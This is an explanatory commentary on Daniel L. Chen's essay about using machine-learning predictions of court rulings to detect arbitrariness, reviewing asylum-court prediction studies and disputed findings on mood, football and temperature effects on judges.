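# Daniel L. Chen's "Machine Learning and the Rule of Law"

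## What is the essay, and what does it claim?

*Machine Learning and the Rule of Law* (2019) is a nine-page essay by Daniel L. Chen, an economist who studies how judges decide. It concerns predictive judicial analytics, the use of statistical models to predict judges' decisions and study what drives them. Chen argues that such models could make the law fairer by showing where judges are most likely to be swayed by improper influences. To find these influences, he proposes examining the rulings that a model predicts poorly.

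Chen is a research director at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, with posts at the Toulouse School of Economics and the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse. In much of his work, he assembles very large sets of court records and searches them for influences that have no place in the law. For *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* (2018), a companion article to the essay, he used 380,000 cases from the US Circuit Courts (the federal courts of appeals) going back to 1891, millions of criminal sentences, and the government's records of asylum cases.

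The essay is chapter 16, pages 433 to 441, of SFI Press' *Law as Data*, a volume on computational legal analysis, which treats legal texts as data for statistics. The book grew out of a working group at the Santa Fe Institute, according to the publisher's announcement, *‘Law as Data’ explores radical leap for legal analysis*, and came out on 30 May 2019. Its editors, the law professor Michael A. Livermore and the mathematician and computer scientist Daniel N. Rockmore, sorted the chapters into four parts: Frameworks, Investigation, Exploration and Conjecture. Chen's essay is in Conjecture, where the only other chapter is the editors' own closing one. Two chapters that he wrote with others, on representing cases as vectors and on lawyers' voices at the Supreme Court, are in Exploration. Conjecture is a fitting heading for the essay because it is a short argument for a use of prediction, and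 the studies behind it appeared elsewhere.

Two working papers preceded the chapter, both in December 2018: *Machine learning and the rule of law* from the Toulouse School of Economics (number 18-975) and *Machine Learning and Rule of Law* from the Institute for Advanced Study (number 18-88). In January 2019 Chen posted a 12-page version of *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law* on SSRN, an online archive for social science. The abstract hardly changed before publication. It also resembles the abstracts of the companion article and of *Using Machine Learning to Detect Human Rights Abuses*, a draft from April 2018, so the three texts are easy to mix up. In the essay Chen promises gains only in fairness, whereas in the other two he also promises gains in efficiency.

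### The opening list

Chen begins by claiming that social scientists have amply documented arbitrariness, unfairness and discrimination in the US legal system, then lists examples. Federal appeals judges become more politicized before elections and more unified during wars. Asylum judges are two percentage points more likely to deny asylum if they granted it in the previous case. Other apparent influences on outcomes are politics, race, masculinity, birthdays, football results, the time of day, the weather, names, shared biographies and dialects.

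Some of these entries are hard to understand without the studies behind them, which Chen describes in the companion article. "Masculinity" refers to how masculine a lawyer's voice sounded to outside listeners, who heard only the standard sentence lawyers use to open their argument at the Supreme Court. "Birthdays" means that a judge sentenced a defendant on the defendant's birthday, and "name" means that the judge and defendant shared a first initial. The football studies compare rulings after a team's win with rulings after a loss.

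The last group on the list comes from laboratory experiments in which judges made familiar reasoning errors on test problems. One is anchoring, in which a person's estimate shifts towards a number they have just heard. Another is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as foreseeable once it has happened.

These influences are open to different objections. A judge's politics may go together with a legal philosophy, and lawyers can argue over whether a difference in philosophy is a defect at all, but nobody can defend a football result as a reason for deporting someone. The trivial influences are therefore more useful to Chen than their importance would suggest, because they can't be defended as a different reading of the law. They are also where the essay relies most on Chen's own research, some of it in working papers. On the time of day, he cites a study of his own and a reply by Shai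 Danziger and colleagues to critics of their research.

Chen concludes from the list that the main question for policymakers is now "what, if anything, can be done" about these problems, rather than whether they exist. He answers that statistical and machine-learning methods, "from causal inference to deep learning", hold "at least some promise". (Causal inference methods distinguish causes from mere correlations, and deep learning uses neural networks with many layers.) This step does not require every item on the list to hold up, only that improper influences reach some rulings and that a model can help find which ones.

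The bibliography gives a fair idea of the material Chen has in mind. Besides the studies in the opening list, it includes work on predicting asylum rulings early, on algorithms as prosecutors, on judges' writings as a guide to how harshly they sentence, and on the effect of economic ideas on American courts. It also includes *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, by Devin Pope, Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers. Its inclusion fits the interpretation of the columnist of The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve*, who read the essay as a call to show judges their particular pitfalls rather than brand them as bigots.

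### Equal treatment

The rule of law is the idea that general rules, not the preferences of whoever holds power, should determine how the state treats people. It includes equal treatment, which means that two people whose cases are alike in every relevant way should get the same result. To apply this to data, someone has to say which differences are relevant.

In the companion article Chen does so with two sets of features. The legally relevant features, X, are facts about a case that ought to affect its outcome, such as what the defendant did. The irrelevant features, W, ought not to affect it. In his slides for *AI and Rule of Law* Chen gives race, gender, masculinity, name, football, weather, the judge's lunchtime and the preceding case as examples of W. He then writes the outcome Y as

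Y = f(X) + ε

where f is the rule that leads from the relevant facts to a result, and ε is whatever the rule leaves unexplained. Justice in this sense puts two conditions on W. The outcome must be independent of W, and so must the variance of ε, which measures how widely outcomes scatter around what the rule would give.

The condition on variance is the less obvious of the two. Two groups of defendants might commit the same offences and receive the same average sentence, but in one group nearly everyone gets about two years, while in the other some walk free and others get four. Comparing the averages would miss that members of the second group faced much more uncertainty about their sentences. The predictability of rulings can therefore itself be a matter of fairness, and a predictive model can measure it.

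Chen bases the division between X and W on what he calls the control principle, which holds that people can be morally assessed only for what depends on factors under their control. X then covers the consequences of choices, and W covers what people cannot change. The principle does not fit every case. Asylum applicants do not choose their nationality, but the danger in their home country is central to their claim, and Chen allows that during a violent conflict the country and the date might properly decide the case. In the April 2018 draft, he also notes that W can include things people are able to change if these express their identity. It is safer to define X and W by what the law ought to count. A person has to make that judgement before the analysis starts, because no model can supply it.

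### Prediction and accuracy

A prediction here is the outcome, or the probability of an outcome, that a model gives for a case. To build the model, researchers turn each past case into a row of data with its features (nationality, date, judge, perhaps the weather) and its result. In training, an algorithm searches for the combination of features that best reproduces the known results. A flexible enough model can do this by memorising them, so the researchers test it on cases they left out of training.

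In *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications*, Chen and Eagel (2017) trained models on all cases up to the end of one year and tested them on later ones. They got the best results with a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, each sorting cases by a series of simple questions. Using only information from before the decision date, their model classified 82 percent of refugee cases correctly by 2013.

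The 82 percent figure is the model's predictive accuracy, the share of decisions it gets right, and it means little without a baseline. Asylum judges in Chen's data grant about 35 percent of claims, so always guessing "denied", without knowing anything about the case, would be right about 65 percent of the time. The model improves on that by about 17 percentage points.

The restriction to earlier information also matters. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) describes a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only a small minority did so, and with much lower accuracy. A common mistake was to give the model the text of the judgment, which contains the verdict. Computer scientists call this leakage, and it inflates accuracy.

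Even properly measured accuracy does not show whether rulings are just. If the weather sways judges, a model that includes the weather will predict their rulings better, so Chen warns in the companion article that accuracy "is not always a good thing". A machine that copied past rulings perfectly would also copy their biases.

### The thesis

Chen's central claim, stated in the abstract, is that "low predictive accuracy may identify cases of judicial 'indifference'". He uses "indifference" to mean a weak preference between outcomes, where the characteristics of the case and the judge together do not push the judge firmly either way. He adds that biases may have more influence in such cases.

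Suppose a judge grants 95 of 100 asylum claims with overwhelming evidence and 52 of 100 middling claims. A model that predicts rulings only from the strength of the evidence will be right 95 times in the first group and 52 times in the second. If a bad mood or a lost football game can tip a ruling at all, it is more likely to do so among the middling claims, where the evidence doesn't strongly favor either outcome. The model's low accuracy on those claims shows where to look for such influences, but it doesn't show that anything improper happened.

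Chen is interested in how a model's accuracy varies with the attributes of judges and the characteristics of cases, rather than in its overall score. Indifference depends on both the judge and the case, since the same facts may lead one judge to a clear decision and leave a colleague undecided.

The word "may" is also important because a model can fail when the data omit something that the judge rightly took into account, or when the world has changed since the training cases. Chen found that 40 percent of the asylum model's errors involved applicants from Congo within a single year, and he noted the war there, so these errors are hardly a sign that a judge did not care.

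A careless reader could mistake Chen's thesis for its opposite, that predictable judges are arbitrary, probably because of a companion study he cites. *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, including Chen, 2017) predicted rulings at the time a case reaches a judge, before any hearing. It found that highly predictable judges tend to hold fewer hearing sessions, and raised the possibility that these judges make snap or predetermined judgments. High accuracy is a warning sign in that study because the judge has not yet heard the facts. Chen's April 2018 draft adds to the confusion by also using "indifference" for judges who appear to ignore the circumstances of a case, though such judges may have very firm preferences.

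The two ideas are compatible. A judge may have decided before the hearing, or may hear everything and still lean neither way, and these failings would affect a model's predictions differently. Neither idea implies that predictability is bad in itself. A court that granted every well-founded claim would rightly be highly predictable.

### Random assignment

Judges are also hard to compare because their caseloads may differ. If one judge hears mostly claims from a war zone and another hears mostly weak claims, they will grant asylum at different rates, and a model will predict their decisions with different accuracy, even if both apply the law identically.

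Many American courts remove most of this difficulty by assigning cases at random. Chen describes how the Circuit Courts use a lottery to draw panels of three from a pool of 8 to 40 judges. Asylum applicants are also assigned a judge at random. Over many cases, each judge in a pool therefore receives a similar mix of strong and weak claims. The mix is similar even in qualities that nobody recorded, such as how convincing a witness was, which statistical methods could not adjust for. A lasting difference in how two judges in the same pool decide cases therefore points to the judges rather than their caseloads.

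The comparison works only within a pool, because a lottery in one city doesn't make its cases similar to another city's, and cases from different years may also differ. A gap between two judges also doesn't show which of them, if either, is right about the law. But the applicant did not choose the judge, and under Chen's definition, which judge the applicant happened to get belongs with W.

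## How can a prediction show that a ruling was arbitrary?

No model can show that a particular ruling was arbitrary. At most, researchers can use one to find a pattern across many rulings that would be hard to explain if judges were deciding on the relevant facts alone. Chen's essay and its companion papers contain three such patterns:

- Irrelevant features, such as the weather, help to predict rulings.
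- Rulings are hard to predict from the legally relevant facts, which may mean that the judge was indifferent.
- Rulings are easy to predict before the hearing, which may mean that the judge made a snap or predetermined judgment.

The last two are easy to confuse because Chen uses "indifference" both for a weak preference and for ignoring the circumstances of a case, but the evidence for each is quite different.

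### Irrelevant features that improve the prediction

The most direct test compares two models. A researcher trains one on the legally relevant features, X, and another on both X and the legally irrelevant features, W, then tests both on cases not used in training. If adding W reliably improves the predictions, the rulings depend on W or on something correlated with it.

In terms of the equation Y = f(X) + ε, such a result violates the condition that the outcome be independent of W. Chen writes this condition as y ⊥ W, but a fair court could violate it in that form. If the men in a court's caseload have committed more serious offences than the women, they will get longer sentences on average, and sex will predict sentence length even if no judge considers it. The condition should therefore apply only among cases with the same relevant facts, which statisticians write as Y ⊥ W | X. The condition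 on the variance of ε should be restricted in the same way.

Even then, W may stand in for a relevant fact that nobody recorded. For example, if a clerk schedules short, weak cases just before lunch, the hour will help predict the rulings even when hunger has no effect on the judge.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying features that are assigned at random. In *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, Mahari and Lera (2024) examined 112,312 civil lawsuits in the US District Courts, the federal trial courts. They showed that cases were assigned to judges at random, yet facts from the judges' biographies predicted the rulings. They could also predict later judgments from the citations that judges had made early in their careers. Because assignment was random, differences in the strength of the cases that judges received can't explain why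 their backgrounds predict rulings. Differences in legal philosophy may still explain it, and some lawyers would consider a judge's legal philosophy relevant. A defendant's race isn't randomly assigned, so unrecorded facts might still explain a racial gap in outcomes.

Another approach is to check whether the effect appears only where an improper influence would produce it. In the birthday research that Chen summarises, American judges rounded down the number of days in a sentence on the defendant's birthday, but not on the days before or after, and the number of months didn't change. French judges were more lenient on birthdays only if the defendant was in court. An unrecorded legal fact could explain this only if it varied with both the date and the defendant's presence. Similarly, dissents rise before a presidential election when Chen sorts cases by the date the court published its decision,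 but not when he uses other dates in a case's history. If the courts were getting a different mix of cases in election years, one would expect some rise with the other dates too.

### Differences in prediction and differences in accuracy

Researchers can test only the influences they have recorded, and there will always be others. Chen cites the American jurist Jerome Frank, who thought that a judge's individual quirks often mattered more than politics or economics. People often caricature this view as "what the judge had for breakfast", an influence that courts don't record. Chen proposes estimating the combined effect of such influences from how widely rulings vary around a model's predictions.

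He separates two ways in which judges can differ, using the letter j to label the judge:

Y = f_j(X) + ε (differences in predictions)

Y = f_j(X) + ε_j (differences in prediction accuracy as well)

A difference in f_j means that judges follow different rules. One might give 24 months for a certain kind of burglary, while another gives 36. A difference in ε_j means that one judge's decisions scatter more widely than another's. Two judges might both average 24 months for that burglary, but one stays between 23 and 25 while the other ranges from 20 to 28. Chen calls such gaps in predictive accuracy "difference in indifference".

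### The parabola

In the April 2018 draft, Chen uses a parabola to explain why a judge's indifference would lead to scattered decisions. The curve shows how much a judge would mind departing from the sentence that seems right. It is lowest at that sentence and rises on either side. Small departures bother the judge little, since the defendant is the one who goes to jail. If the judge cares less about the outcome, the parabola is flatter, and the decisions become less predictable even though the model's prediction stays the same.

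A simple formula for such a curve is k(y − y*)², where y is the sentence, y* is the sentence the judge prefers, and k is the steepness. Now suppose that a bad mood pulls the judge towards harshness with a force b. The judge picks the sentence that minimises k(y − y*)² − by, which works out as

y = y* + b/(2k)

The bias therefore moves the sentence further when k is small. The two judges from the burglary example have the same average and the same moods, and differ only in how much they mind being wrong. If both prefer a sentence of 24 months and are in a bad mood (b = 2), the judge with k = 1 gives 25 months and the judge with k = 0.25 gives 28. In an equally good mood (b = −2), they give 23 and 20.

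*Artificial Intelligence Could Lead to a More Equitable Judiciary*, a 2019 UNC School of Law post about the working paper, gets the order of events wrong. It reports that extralegal factors gain influence as a judge strays from the legally optimal outcome. In Chen's account, the judge's weak preference comes first and makes it easy to stray, and an extralegal factor then leads the judge to do so.

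Chen connects this reasoning to a remark by the psychologist Uri Simonsohn, which Chen quotes on his slide about the essay. Simonsohn says that the many moderate biases psychologists find in the laboratory are more likely to be detectable outside it when people are close to indifferent. For Chen, the football results and birthdays are improper influences in themselves, and they therefore also suggest that the judge did not lean firmly either way, which would leave room for influences that nobody measured.

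### The same bias in a close case and a clear one

Asylum rulings are yes-or-no decisions, so a bias changes the probability of a grant rather than the size of a sentence. A common way to model this is the logistic function. It combines everything that bears on the ruling into a single index, z, and turns the index into a probability:

P(grant) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An index of 0 gives a 50% chance of a grant (a close case), and an index of 3 gives 95.3% (a clear one). Suppose that a judge's good mood adds 0.2 to the index. The chance rises from 50% to about 55% in the close case, but only from 95.3% to about 96.1% in the clear one. Among 1,000 applicants of each kind, the good mood would produce about 50 extra grants in the close group and 8 in the clear one. Nobody could tell which 50 applicants received asylum because of the judge's mood, so the evidence can't show that any single ruling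 was arbitrary.

In this model, if p is the probability of a grant, the slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. A small bias therefore changes the probability of a grant most in the cases that are hardest to predict.

But this result depends on the push being small and roughly equal in every case, and prejudice needn't be either. If a judge's hostility to one nationality took 6 off the index, an applicant with a 95.3% chance would be left with 4.7%. The judge's rulings on that nationality would be as predictable as before, because the model would correctly predict denials. Researchers can therefore use low accuracy to look for weak influences in close cases, but they would miss strong, consistent discrimination. To find that, they have to test the effect of nationality or race directly.

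### When the decisive facts are missing

The example uses the judge's actual probabilities, but a researcher has only a model's estimates of them, which can be far off. Suppose that a medical report either supports or undermines each applicant's account of torture, and that the data don't include these reports. Half the applicants have an index of 3 and half have an index of −3, so an attentive judge grants about 95% of the well-supported claims and 5% of the others. A model without the reports gives every applicant a 50% chance and is right half the time, as it would be for a judge who flipped a coin.

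A researcher can, at least in principle, tell these judges apart by how strongly irrelevant factors affect them. A good mood that raises a truly undecided judge's grant rate from 50% to 55% would raise the attentive judge's only from 50% to about 50.9%, because every case is clear to the attentive judge. So a researcher who finds low accuracy should check whether the irrelevant features on record have a larger effect where accuracy is low. If they don't, missing facts are the better explanation.

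By the usual statistical standards, this check would need about 1,600 rulings in each mood to reliably detect a shift of five percentage points. Chen's asylum records cover half a million decisions by 441 judges, or about 1,100 per judge. The check could therefore work for a large group of judges, but it would be weak evidence about most individuals.

Missing facts cause errors in practice. The war in Congo is a plausible reason for many of the asylum model's mistakes. But Chen and Eagel traced those mistakes to a single court, and a war should affect Congolese claims in every court. Perhaps most of the applicants lived near that court, or something had changed in the court itself. Low accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right.

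*On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors* considers the opposite interpretation of a failed prediction. If a predictor that does well in testing gives the "normal" decision, a judge would depart from it only when the case had special circumstances, so a surprising ruling might be evidence of care. The paper treats this idea as an assumption to examine, and Chen's inference from low accuracy to indifference deserves the same caution.

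Low predictive accuracy is also hard to interpret because of which cases reach court. In Kellogg Insight's *Is it a coin flip or is it justice*, the economist Alvaro Sandroni argues that judges cannot be giving every case their full attention. If they were, only hard cases would go to court, because a party with a clearly losing argument would have no reason to go on. Judges would then be wasting their time on nearly balanced arguments. If Sandroni is right, some inattention is normal in court, and so are hard cases whose outcomes are difficult to predict however conscientious the judge. Low accuracy may still show where bias could enter, since hard cases leave room for it, but it is much weaker evidence of how hard the judge tried.

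### Judges who always rule the same way

Accuracy also depends on how often a judge grants asylum, for reasons unrelated to indifference. Someone who guesses "denied" every time will be right about 90% of the time for a judge who grants 10% of claims, but only half the time for a judge who grants 50%. The probability of a grant fixes the variance of a yes-or-no ruling, whereas the average and spread of prison sentences can vary separately, so some of what looks like a difference in ε_j is a difference in f_j. A fair comparison measures how much a model improves on always guessing each judge's more common ruling.

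A judge who denies every claim is the extreme case. The model always predicts the ruling correctly, and the weather, the football and the applicant's race make no difference to it. Within that judge's own cases, both of Chen's conditions on W hold perfectly. But the other half of his definition, that the relevant facts "should improve predictions", fails because the strength of a claim has no effect on its outcome.

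### Prediction before the hearing

Early predictability is meant to identify judges who give little consideration to the details of a case. Dunn and colleagues used only the date, the applicant's nationality, the judge and the court. Chen explains the reasoning with an extreme case. If a model could predict every outcome after a judge was assigned but before the judge had looked into the claim, the judges could not have taken account of any differences between cases that the data left out.

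That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a judge may listen carefully to a hundred asylum applicants from a city under bombardment and find each time that the danger is real. A different story would have changed the result, so the hearings mattered, even though they confirmed what the nationality and date already suggested.

Chen replies that if conditions in the applicant's country settle these cases, they should settle them for every judge, so large gaps between judges in early predictability suggest that something else is influencing the rulings. This is a good argument when judges are randomly assigned cases from the same pool, but it doesn't identify which judge is at fault. One judge might rightly grant every claim from a country in the middle of a massacre, while a less predictable colleague searches the same claims for reasons to deny a few.

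It also matters which features make the early prediction accurate. Nationality and date can be legally relevant, but the identity of a randomly assigned judge can't. A researcher can leave out each feature in turn and measure how much accuracy falls. If most of the loss comes from leaving out the judge's identity, the outcome depends heavily on which judge happened to get the case.

### How the same judge can look both too predictable and not predictable enough

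Low accuracy can be a sign that a judge is indifferent to the case, and early predictability a sign that the judgment was predetermined. A judge who holds long hearings and decides on what comes out of them will be hard to predict when the case opens. This is evidence against a predetermined judgment, but a careless analyst looking for indifference would count it against the judge. An overall accuracy score is therefore no use for ranking judges. A more informative test is to predict the same rulings twice, once from what was available at the opening and once from the full record before the decision. The comparison should stay within one pool of judges and account for each judge's grant rate.

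| Accuracy at the opening | Accuracy from the full record | Possible failing | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Something irrelevant on the day, such as the weather, drove the ruling | The hearing brought out the decisive facts |
| High | About the same | The judge had already decided | The hearing confirmed what the opening facts suggested |
| Low | Low | The judge leaned neither way, and irrelevant influences tipped the ruling | The decisive facts are missing from the record |

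Both warning signs can appear in one set of rulings if the models use different features. For example, a court might assign cases by lottery to two judges, one of whom grants every claim while the other denies every claim. A model that has only the relevant facts will be right about half the time, but adding the judge's name, which is available as soon as the case is assigned, lets it predict every ruling before the hearing. The first model's low accuracy would not show that the judges are indifferent, because neither has a weak preference.

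The signs can also appear in different parts of one judge's work. A judge might deny all claims from one country without really listening and waver over claims from another. The average accuracy of predictions across both countries would look ordinary.

In the April 2018 draft, Chen notes that how much a judge finds out about X may depend on the judge's preferences. A judge who hardly minds being wrong has little reason to collect facts. Without them, the judge might rule by habit, such as denying claims from a certain country, which makes the rulings predictable from the start, or by the mood of the day, which makes them unpredictable. A researcher who looks for only one of these patterns will miss some of the judges who care little about being wrong.

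## What do the court data show?

In Chen's asylum data, an applicant's chances depend heavily on which judge hears the case. The weather, football and the judge's previous ruling appear to have much smaller effects, and some findings of this kind have not held up when reanalyzed. Two studies from 2017 trained models to predict asylum rulings, and several others tried to isolate the effect of a single factor.

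### Predicting a case when it opens

Dunn and colleagues used 602,500 asylum records, 35% of which ended in a grant, so always guessing "denied" would be right 65% of the time. They trained random forests on four fifths of the records and tested them on the rest. They also trained separate models on different sets of features to see what each fact contributed.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Gain over always guessing "denied" |
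|---|---|---|
| Opening date | 65% | 0 points |
| Hearing identifier (apparently the location) | 67% | 2 points |
| Nationality and language | 70% | 5 points |
| Judge | 71% | 6 points |
| Opening date, nationality and language | 72% | 7 points |
| Judge and opening date | 73% | 8 points |
| Judge and nationality | 76% | 11 points |
| Judge, nationality and opening date | 78% | 13 points |
| All features | 82% | 17 points |

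An applicant's nationality helps predict asylum decisions because grant rates differ between countries. Judges granted 53% of Chinese claims but fewer than 9% of Salvadoran ones. Knowing who the judge is improves predictions slightly more than knowing the applicant's nationality and language, which is troubling if the decision isn't supposed to depend on the judge.

Some of the six points gained from the judge's identity are due to the court, though, because the judge's identity also indicates roughly where the case is. Grant rates ranged from 51% in New York to 23% in Florida. These differences may reflect different caseloads, but grant rates also vary widely within a single court. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) describes a four-year period in New York when two judges granted fewer than 10% of claims and three others granted more than 80%.

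It isn't clear how much of the 82% counts as early predictability. Dunn and colleagues write that their full model used only features available when the applicant received the first notice of the case, and that they checked each feature for this with the help of immigration lawyers. In his later article, Chen prints the same results but labels that row "at case completion", and gives 78% as the accuracy at the opening. Both descriptions can't be right. One of the features was whether the applicant had a lawyer, which can change after a case opens. The safer figure for early predictability is 78%, since the judge, nationality and date are all known at the start. (The 2017 abstract adds a third version, 80% from the judge and nationality alone, but the paper's own table gives 76% for that pair.)

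If Chen's label is correct, everything the court recorded after a case opened added only four points. This could be because judges make up their minds early, or because the database contains little about what happened at the hearing. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that the records may omit facts that would explain the final decision.

The finding that highly predictable judges held fewer hearing sessions is more direct evidence of snap judgments. But Dunn and colleagues also found that judges became more predictable as their grant rates fell. They note that this is partly a mechanical effect of ruling the same way more often. In a later article, Chen reports that judges with high grant rates held more sessions, even though many of them were also predictable. The short proceedings may therefore have more to do with denying claims than with being predictable. Comparing judges who grant asylum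 at the same rate would help separate the two explanations.

The same evidence fits poorly with the essay's thesis. If low accuracy were mainly a sign of indifference, we would expect the unpredictable judges to put in less effort, yet they held more hearings. Dunn and colleagues conclude that these judges are "not simply flipping a coin". This favors the more innocent explanation that the hearings brought out facts missing from the data, but it doesn't refute Chen, because a judge can hold many hearings and still end up undecided.

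### A disputed baseline

Chen and Eagel reached 82% accuracy by 2013, using a set of 492,903 hearings. They predicted each year's rulings from those of earlier years. This is a harder and more realistic test than holding back a fifth of the records, which may let a model learn from a judge's later rulings.

They describe this as using only data from before the decision, but later in the paper they acknowledge that a few features used information from after it. One was the judge's average grant rate, which excluded the current ruling but included later ones. Without such features, accuracy averaged 79% over the whole period.

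The baseline is also uncertain. In Chen and Eagel's table of results for all years, the model made 384,827 correct predictions, or 78%. Judges denied 75% of the claims, so the model beat always guessing "denied" by only about three points. The 17-point gain comes from comparing the model's accuracy in its final year with a 65% baseline for all years.

The model's accuracy was only three points higher than that of always guessing "denied", but this gap understates how well the model did, because always guessing "denied" would miss every grant. According to the table, the model correctly identified 76% of the grants and 79% of the denials.

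The table is also doubtful. Chen's later article gives the average grant rate in these data as about 35%, not 25%. Chen and Eagel report grant rates of 30% for male judges and 45% for female judges, which could hardly average 25%. The model's predicted grants, however, make up exactly 35% of the table's total. Perhaps Chen and Eagel swapped the labels for predicted and actual outcomes. If so, the right baseline is 65%, the gain is 13 points, and the model correctly predicted only 55% of the grants. But they also mention a ratio of about three denials to one grant in the text, so the paper alone isn't enough to tell whether the labels were swapped.

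### How much the weather contributed

Chen and Eagel gave their model 137 features and measured how much it relied on each. Patterns in the past rulings of the judge and the court made up 49% of the total weight, information about the case 20%, facts about the judge 11%, and the weather about 2%. When they removed the features that used later information, the weather's share rose to 3%, while the share for nationality alone rose from 2.4% to 10%.

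Chen and Loecher (2019), in *Mood and the Malleability of Moral Reasoning*, cite the original weights as evidence that irrelevant factors such as the weather matter about as much as nationality or having a lawyer. The comparison is poor because it sets six weather features together against single facts about the case, and because the model already used each judge's record, including future rulings. Once Chen and Eagel removed the future rulings, nationality had more than three times the weight of all the weather features combined.

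The low weight doesn't prove that the weather has no effect, either. Chen and Eagel suspect that the model had already learned each court's usual temperature from its location. A small effect can also be real without improving accuracy. If good weather raised an applicant's chance of success from 39% to 41%, for example, the model would predict "denied" in both cases. To measure influences this small, researchers need to compare rulings that are as similar as possible in every other respect.

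### The previous ruling

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue tested whether granting asylum in one case makes a judge less likely to grant it in the next. They suspected the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a random sequence must soon even out. A judge who has just granted two claims might expect the next one to be weak even before looking at it.

Their design relies on random assignment and on judges normally taking cases in the order they were filed, so a strong claim shouldn't tend to follow a weak one. A surge of strong claims from a war zone would make neighbouring cases more alike, which would hide the effect rather than create it. The researchers also adjusted for the judge's last five decisions, recent decisions by other judges in the same court, and the judge's usual grant rate for similar applicants.

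These adjustments matter because the raw pattern is the opposite. In Chen and Eagel's data, a judge who had granted more of the last five claims was more likely to grant the next, as one would expect when some judges grant most claims and others grant almost none. Past grants therefore help a model predict a grant, even if each grant slightly lowers the chance of another.

In the full sample of 150,357 decisions, a grant lowered the next applicant's chance of asylum by 0.5 percentage points. The effect reached 3.3 points in narrower samples that left out judges who nearly always ruled the same way and focused on cases where the effect should be stronger. In Chen's later article, the estimates are 1.2 to 1.6 points, based on 106,071 decisions. The essay's figure of two points is higher than the later article's estimates and four times the effect for all judges.

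Chen and colleagues also calculate the share of rulings that the sequence reverses as 2βa(1 − a), where β is the size of the effect and a is the average grant rate. With an effect of 0.5 points and a grant rate of 29%, the share is about 0.2%. For the narrower sample with the largest effect, they put it at 2%.

The effect was stronger among judges with moderate grant rates, after two grants in a row, and when consecutive cases were similar or close in time. It was weaker among experienced judges. Chen's idea of indifference would predict this pattern, although the decisions of a judge who denies nearly everyone can't vary much for any reason.

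The researchers found the same pattern among baseball umpires and among Indian loan officers in an experiment. The loan files came in random order and the decisions had no effect on real loans, so quotas and a wish to appear fair are unlikely explanations there. But the researchers couldn't rule out that a strong case makes the next one look weaker by comparison. That effect would be just as improper in an asylum court, so the legal point doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

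### Football and lawyers

Chen and Loecher compared asylum rulings on Mondays after the local professional football team won its Sunday game with rulings on Mondays after it lost. They compared each judge's rulings with the same judge's rulings on other Mondays, so differences between judges can't explain the result. On average, judges granted asylum about 1.4 percentage points more often after a win than after a loss. Whether the team had played at home made no clear difference.

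The difference was 3.7 points for applicants without a lawyer and close to zero for those with one. Chen and Loecher suggest that a lawyer focuses the judge's attention on the case, so mood has less influence. But only 2,224 of the 22,282 rulings involved applicants without a lawyer. If about half of those came after wins, the effect amounts to about 40 extra grants over two decades. Given the margin of error, the difference for applicants without a lawyer could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6.5 points, and the gap between the effects for the two groups is significant only at the 10% level.

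Several details support the finding. Sunday's result had almost no apparent effect on rulings from the Friday before, which it couldn't have influenced. Compared with Mondays with no game the day before, judges were harsher after losses but no more lenient after wins, and they were harshest after unexpected losses. Earlier research on football and domestic violence had found the same pattern.

It is less certain that the judge's mood is responsible. Chen and Loecher reason that refugees are unlikely to follow American football, so when a refugee has no lawyer, the judge must be the one reacting. But a government lawyer still argues against the claim, and may also be in a bad mood after a loss.

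To address this, Chen and Loecher turned to federal sentencing and divided the judges by birthplace. An unexpected loss raised the chance of a prison sentence by 2.0 points among judges born in the same state as the court, and by 1.1 points among the others. Only the first estimate was statistically significant, and they treat this as evidence that fans react more. But each estimate has a standard error of 0.8 points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

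In another study that supports the general idea, Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's team unexpectedly lost.

### Hungry judges and hot days

The best-known finding of this kind is much less certain. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported, from 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, that the judges granted parole less often the longer it had been since their last meal. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of the prisoners and the timing of the breaks may not have been random. If weaker requests tended to come late in a session, approval rates would fall even if hunger had no effect on the judges.

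The asylum data offer little support for the idea that hunger makes judges harsher. Chen and Eagel found that grant rates rose just before lunch, when hunger should have lowered them. But these are raw averages, so scheduling could explain this pattern too.

The dispute over temperature is more relevant to Chen because it concerns the same courts. Heyes and Saberian reported in *Temperature and Decisions* (2019) that immigration judges made 6.55% fewer decisions in favour of applicants, a drop of about 1.1 percentage points, when it was 10°F warmer outside, even though the hearings took place in air-conditioned buildings.

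Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found serious errors in the data. For example, the court in Arlington, Virginia, was matched with weather readings from Arlington, Texas. About 27% of the cases had ended because the applicant withdrew or abandoned the claim, not because a judge denied it. After he corrected these and other errors, the estimate fell to 0.4 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. When he extended the data from 2000–2004 to 1990–2019, judges granted slightly more applications on warmer days, not fewer. He also found no effect of the weather in more than 460,000 federal sentencing decisions.

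In *Correction to Temperature and Decisions* (2022), Heyes and Saberian accepted several of the corrections but reported that their main result still held for the original period. This time they left out Chinese applicants, about a quarter of the cases, on the grounds that many came under special rules for people fleeing forced sterilisation or abortion.

Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, reviewed the dispute independently and sided with Spamann. Judges disagreed as widely about Chinese applicants as about others, although they should have agreed more if the special rules had left them little discretion. Roodman also checked the original paper's result on parole decisions in California. Using the corrected method, he found that a 10°F rise lowered the chance of parole by 3.6 points in 2012–2015 but by only 0.4 points in 2016–2019, an effect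 that could easily be due to chance. He concluded that the original findings most likely came from publication bias or other selective reporting.

This doesn't rule out an effect of heat in other settings. Roodman mentions studies from Texas and India that found one and an Australian study that found essentially none.

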